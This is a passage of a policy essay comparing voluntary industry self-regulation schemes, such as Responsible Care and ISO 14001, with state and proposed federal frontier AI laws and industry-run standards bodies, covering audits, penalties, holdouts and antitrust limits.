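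Later studies are less encouraging. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no detectable average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, looked at 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could easily have missed a small improvement. The emissions study is less likely to have missed one, because plants emit toxic chemicals all the time.

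This weakens the hope that adding an auditor will fix a weak AI scheme. The certifiers may have been checking the wrong thing, since a plant can have an excellent system for managing waste and still produce a lot of it. The American Chemistry Council, as the trade association is now called, reports that nearly 1,200 of its members' facilities undergo third-party audits (American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025)), but that figure doesn't measure what the audits achieve.

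### Green clubs and the rules they need

The political scientists Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski developed a theory of why some of these programs work better than others, most fully in their 2006 book *The Voluntary Environmentalists*. They treat a voluntary program as a club that, like a golf club, offers members a benefit it can deny to everyone else. In a "green club", that benefit is the good reputation that comes with the label. The club has to attract members and then stop them from shirking.

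Stricter entry standards make a club's label worth more but deter companies from joining. Prakash and Potoski look for three safeguards against shirking, which are outside audits, publication of the results, and punishment by the club. They call a club with all three a "strong sword" and one with only audits a "weak sword".

| Scheme | Who checks | Must the results be public? | What happens to a member that falls short |
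|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | The company itself | No | Expulsion in theory, never in practice |
| ISO 14001 | An outside auditor | No | It can lose its certificate |
| White House accord | An auditor the company hires | No | Nothing specified |

ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management, first published in 1996. A certified plant has a written policy, sets targets, trains its staff and brings in an outside auditor, but the standard sets no limit on emissions. Prakash and Potoski studied more than 3,000 American plants that were major sources of air pollution, and found that certified plants cut their emissions more than the others. In another study, certified plants also complied better with government regulations. Prakash and Potoski tried to account for each plant's past record and its decision to seek certification.

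Weak enforcement through audits seems to have worked for ISO 14001 but made no detectable difference to Responsible Care. The Responsible Care studies are probably the better guide to what audits add, because they examine a rule change that applied to all members at once. Plants choose whether to seek ISO 14001, and statistical methods can't fully correct for differences between those that do and those that don't. All the plants in the ISO 14001 emissions study were also subject to inspection under the Clean Air Act, so the certificate may have helped mainly where a regulator was already watching.

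### When to expel a member

An invented example shows why a club needs punishment. Suppose real care costs a company $8 million a year and convincing paperwork costs $1 million. The label is worth $5 million to a company that customers already trust, and $15 million to one they don't. The trusted company would lose $3 million by joining and taking real care, so it stays out. The distrusted company joins, does only the paperwork, and gains a net $14 million.

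The distrusted company would earn $7 million if it became careful. It will become careful only if the chance of being caught and expelled for cheating is above 47%. If the club also takes a $30 million deposit from each member and keeps it when a member is expelled for cheating, the chance of being caught needs to be only about 16%. A deposit can therefore make up for limited inspections, but the club must be confident that it won't expel careful members by mistake.

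If a club of six frontier AI developers expels its least careful member, that company escapes the club's checks and goes on building models. The club should therefore try milder punishments first, such as publishing the failure and suspending the reward, and have a regulator to which it can refer serious cases. American nuclear operators had both a club and a regulator. King and Lenox report that INPO, the operators' inspection body, twice passed its assessments to the government's regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

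### Companies that never join

Companies stay outside a scheme for different reasons, and what persuades one may have no effect on another.

A developer may gain more from speed than the reward is worth. Meta, for instance, turned down lighter supervision when it refused to sign the EU's code. A foreign developer may have few customers in the country that offers the reward and no interest in its tax credits or public contracts. A developer that releases its model's weights for anyone to download can't monitor how people use the copies, stop them from removing safeguards or recall the model after an accident, so it may be unable to meet a standard that requires those things.

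Governments and scheme designers have four main ways to respond:

| Response | Whom it is most likely to reach | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Offer a larger reward | Developers that nearly joined | It overpays existing members and gives others a reason to hold out for more |
| Make safety a condition of selling in a market | Foreign developers with many customers there | Developers with few customers there leave, and free downloads still get in |
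| Let commitments bind only once enough rivals have joined | Developers that fear being careful alone | A developer that expects to win the race refuses to sign |
| Set a mandatory floor | Every developer within the law's reach | The floor may be too low, or nobody may enforce it |

A condition on market access will persuade a developer to comply only if compliance costs less than the profits it would lose by leaving. If compliance costs $120 million a year, as in the earlier example, a foreign company that makes $300 million a year in the market will comply, and one that makes $50 million will leave. A company that gives its weights away may earn almost nothing directly from users there, and so have little to lose by leaving. A government could still apply the condition to the cloud services and businesses that run the model, but this would not stop a criminal who runs it on private machines.

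A pledge that takes effect only once enough companies have signed can sometimes replace a larger reward. Suppose the first of six developers to join faces a compliance cost of $120 million, and this cost falls by $12 million for each rival that has joined, because a careful company loses less business when others are careful too. With a reward of $90 million, a company loses $30 million if it joins alone and $6 million if two rivals have joined, but gains $6 million if three have. Nobody wants to go first, although all six would gain if they joined together. A pledge that takes effect only when four companies have signed solves this, because early signers bear no compliance cost until then.

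The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer combined this approach with trade restrictions. It took effect only once at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, and it restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. AI is a harder case because software crosses borders more easily than tanks of gas do.

In September 2026, Elon Musk proposed another way to include outsiders, in which the main American developers and a few of their Chinese competitors would test each other's models before release. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, doubts that Chinese labs would easily agree. Rivals would have a motive to find faults, but they would also have a motive to exaggerate them and a chance to study each other's unreleased products.

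### The floors that states have set

A mandatory floor is a minimum standard that the law imposes on every developer. Rewards can go to developers that exceed it. Three American states have enacted a floor for frontier AI, and a bill in Congress would create a national one.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | What it requires | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | None required |
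| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 | Published frameworks and incident reports | None required |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed in July 2026, takes effect in January 2027 | Similar duties, with stronger protection for whistleblowers | A yearly audit from January 2028 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | A bill in committee | Frameworks that meet federal minimum requirements, incident reports and registration | A yearly audit, plus assessments every six months for the largest developers |

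Under SB 53, companies largely design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and the government can check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, 2026) explains that the aim is to produce evidence for later policy. It argues that California still needs better ways to evaluate models and must ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. A law of this kind makes it harder for a company to hide a weak policy, but doesn't necessarily stop it from having one.

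Illinois went further by requiring audits. The requirement covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). The law also sets rules on auditors' competence, on their conflicts of interest and on publishing their reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Employees can report problems anonymously inside the company and get monthly updates on their reports. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, the Daily Herald reported, and it passed the state's House unanimously.

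The fines are small for companies of this size. Illinois can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. If compliance costs $120 million a year, a company that thought only about fines would ignore the law. A company might still comply to avoid bad publicity, or because an injured person could use the violation in court, but a legal minimum depends heavily on such pressures when the fines are lower than the cost of compliance.

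### What the FRONTIER Act would add

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The text in U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its duties grow with the size of the developer:

- Every frontier developer has to publish a report with each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
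- A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years, also has to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year.
- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over three years, also has to retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO), which reports at least every six months.

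The yearly audit checks whether a developer followed its own framework. The IVO has the more important job of judging whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. It sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't get the findings softened before officials see them. The IVO can also lose its license if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This resembles Bova's vigilant incentive, in which auditors lose money for what they miss. But the developer still chooses its own IVO, as the Foundation for American Innovation notes in an article supporting the bill.

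Violations would carry fines of up to $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year. A $120 million safeguard would be worth buying if the chance of paying the full $365 million were above about a third. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a final one, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Six weeks without its newest model could hurt a company in a race more than the fines would.

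The bill has some weak points. An IVO would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a developer could defend a dangerous model by predicting that it would be very useful. Officials could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them, which is a problem if a smaller company finds a cheap way to train a dangerous model. The bill would also stop states from setting their own audit, transparency and incident-reporting requirements for catastrophic risk, even if a federal administration chose not to enforce the law. State attorneys general who had opted in could still sue developers under the federal law.

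The bill is unlikely to pass soon. The House referred it to committee on July 23, and it was still there in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Kalkar and colleagues still list the FRONTIER Act as a proposal. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

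### The case against mandates

President Trump has called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts his position even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping. House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation on the day the companies signed the White House accord, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). But in a Quinnipiac poll cited by Kalkar and colleagues, 86% of Americans favored mandatory independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down.

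One of the better arguments against mandates is that AI changes too fast. A rule written for this year's models may require useless work next year, and companies will still have to do it. SB 53 partly addresses this by letting companies choose their methods, but that also lets them choose weak ones. Another argument is cost. Some in the industry objected to the audits and data sharing in an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

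Some supporters of faster AI development also fear regulatory capture, in which large companies come to control their regulator. This fear is why the White House had not decided in September whether to support independent auditors, according to 凤凰网's *美国AI大佬白呼吁了* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Wired*. OpenAI and Anthropic's support for the Illinois law fits this worry, but it also fits the simpler explanation that they already did much of what the law requires and wanted their rivals to do it too.

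Politicians can also capture a regulator. Staff at the Commerce Department's center for AI standards, a supposedly independent unit, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would have the same department license IVOs. In August, the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. It had still not released the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders couldn't tell how demanding it was.

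These are good reasons to protect a regulator's independence and review its rules often, but weaker reasons to reject mandatory minimum standards, because a voluntary scheme can be captured just as easily and cannot bind a company that refuses to join.

### A standards body run by the industry

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a middle course in a July 2026 essay. He called for an American-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), with testing that is "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous". FINRA is a private organization that writes and enforces rules for American brokerages under the oversight of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

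The Treasury and the White House science office took up the idea and drafted a preliminary plan for a body through which the main AI labs would regulate themselves. In August, several technology executives, including Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks, phoned the president to object, and officials put the plan aside, according to 凤凰网. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed setting up their own body to test advanced models before release, Rubio-Licht writes, citing CNN. They had not announced one when the report appeared in September.

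FINRA can deal with both outsiders and careless members because a brokerage that serves the public generally has to belong to it, and one that it expels can't go on serving the public. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI founded a body without legal backing, it would be more like Responsible Care with better tests than like FINRA, because Meta could ignore it and any member could leave after a bad result.

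Such a body could still develop tests that a regulator or insurer later adopts, and give its members a common way to compare results. But Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change what companies do without other tools, such as a duty to fix the problems they find. A sensible compromise would let the industry write the technical standards, require every frontier developer by law to join, and have a public agency approve the rules. Brookings points to a similar arrangement in electricity, where an industry-led group overseen by a federal regulator writes rules to prevent blackouts.

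### Keep large companies from writing rules for themselves

The companies that know the most about frontier AI also have the most to gain from keeping competitors out. Audit fees are a fairly small barrier. A company that meets the FRONTIER Act's threshold for large developers spends an average of at least $333 million a year on AI, so a $1 million audit would add about 0.3% to that spending. The content of a standard can be a larger barrier. For example, a rule that developers must be able to withdraw any model they have released would ban open weights entirely, even though it sounds reasonable. Such a rule may be justified on safety grounds at some level of capability, but companies that sell access to closed models shouldn't be the ones to decide that.

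This has happened in other industries. *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a vote on whether a widely used electrical code should allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings. Steel conduit makers recruited 230 people to join the private association that wrote the code and vote against the proposal. They won by 394 votes to 390. The US Supreme Court ruled that their campaign was not exempt from antitrust law.

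An AI standards body could reduce the risk by giving most votes to people with no stake in a developer, publishing the reasons for its decisions, and letting excluded companies appeal. It could also set standards for results, such as how hard it is to steal a model's weights, and let each company decide how to meet them.

Antitrust law also limits what careful companies can do together. American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Sharing a test for biological weapons risks is unlikely to be a problem. An agreement to delay the next generation of models is much riskier because it restricts what customers can buy. Agreeing to cut off a careless rival's supply of chips is also much riskier, because courts could treat it as a boycott. Competitors therefore often can't impose the punishments that would hurt a careless company most without legal risk.

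Brookings wants the federal antitrust agencies to state which kinds of cooperation on AI safety they would accept. The agencies did this for cybersecurity in 2014, when they said that sharing technical information about threats was unlikely to reduce competition and was very different from sharing prices or business plans. That statement was not binding, and a similar one for AI would give companies some reassurance about sharing incident reports but little about agreeing to slow down. Companies that want everyone to wait face less legal risk if they ask lawmakers to require it, since antitrust law generally does not apply to lobbying.
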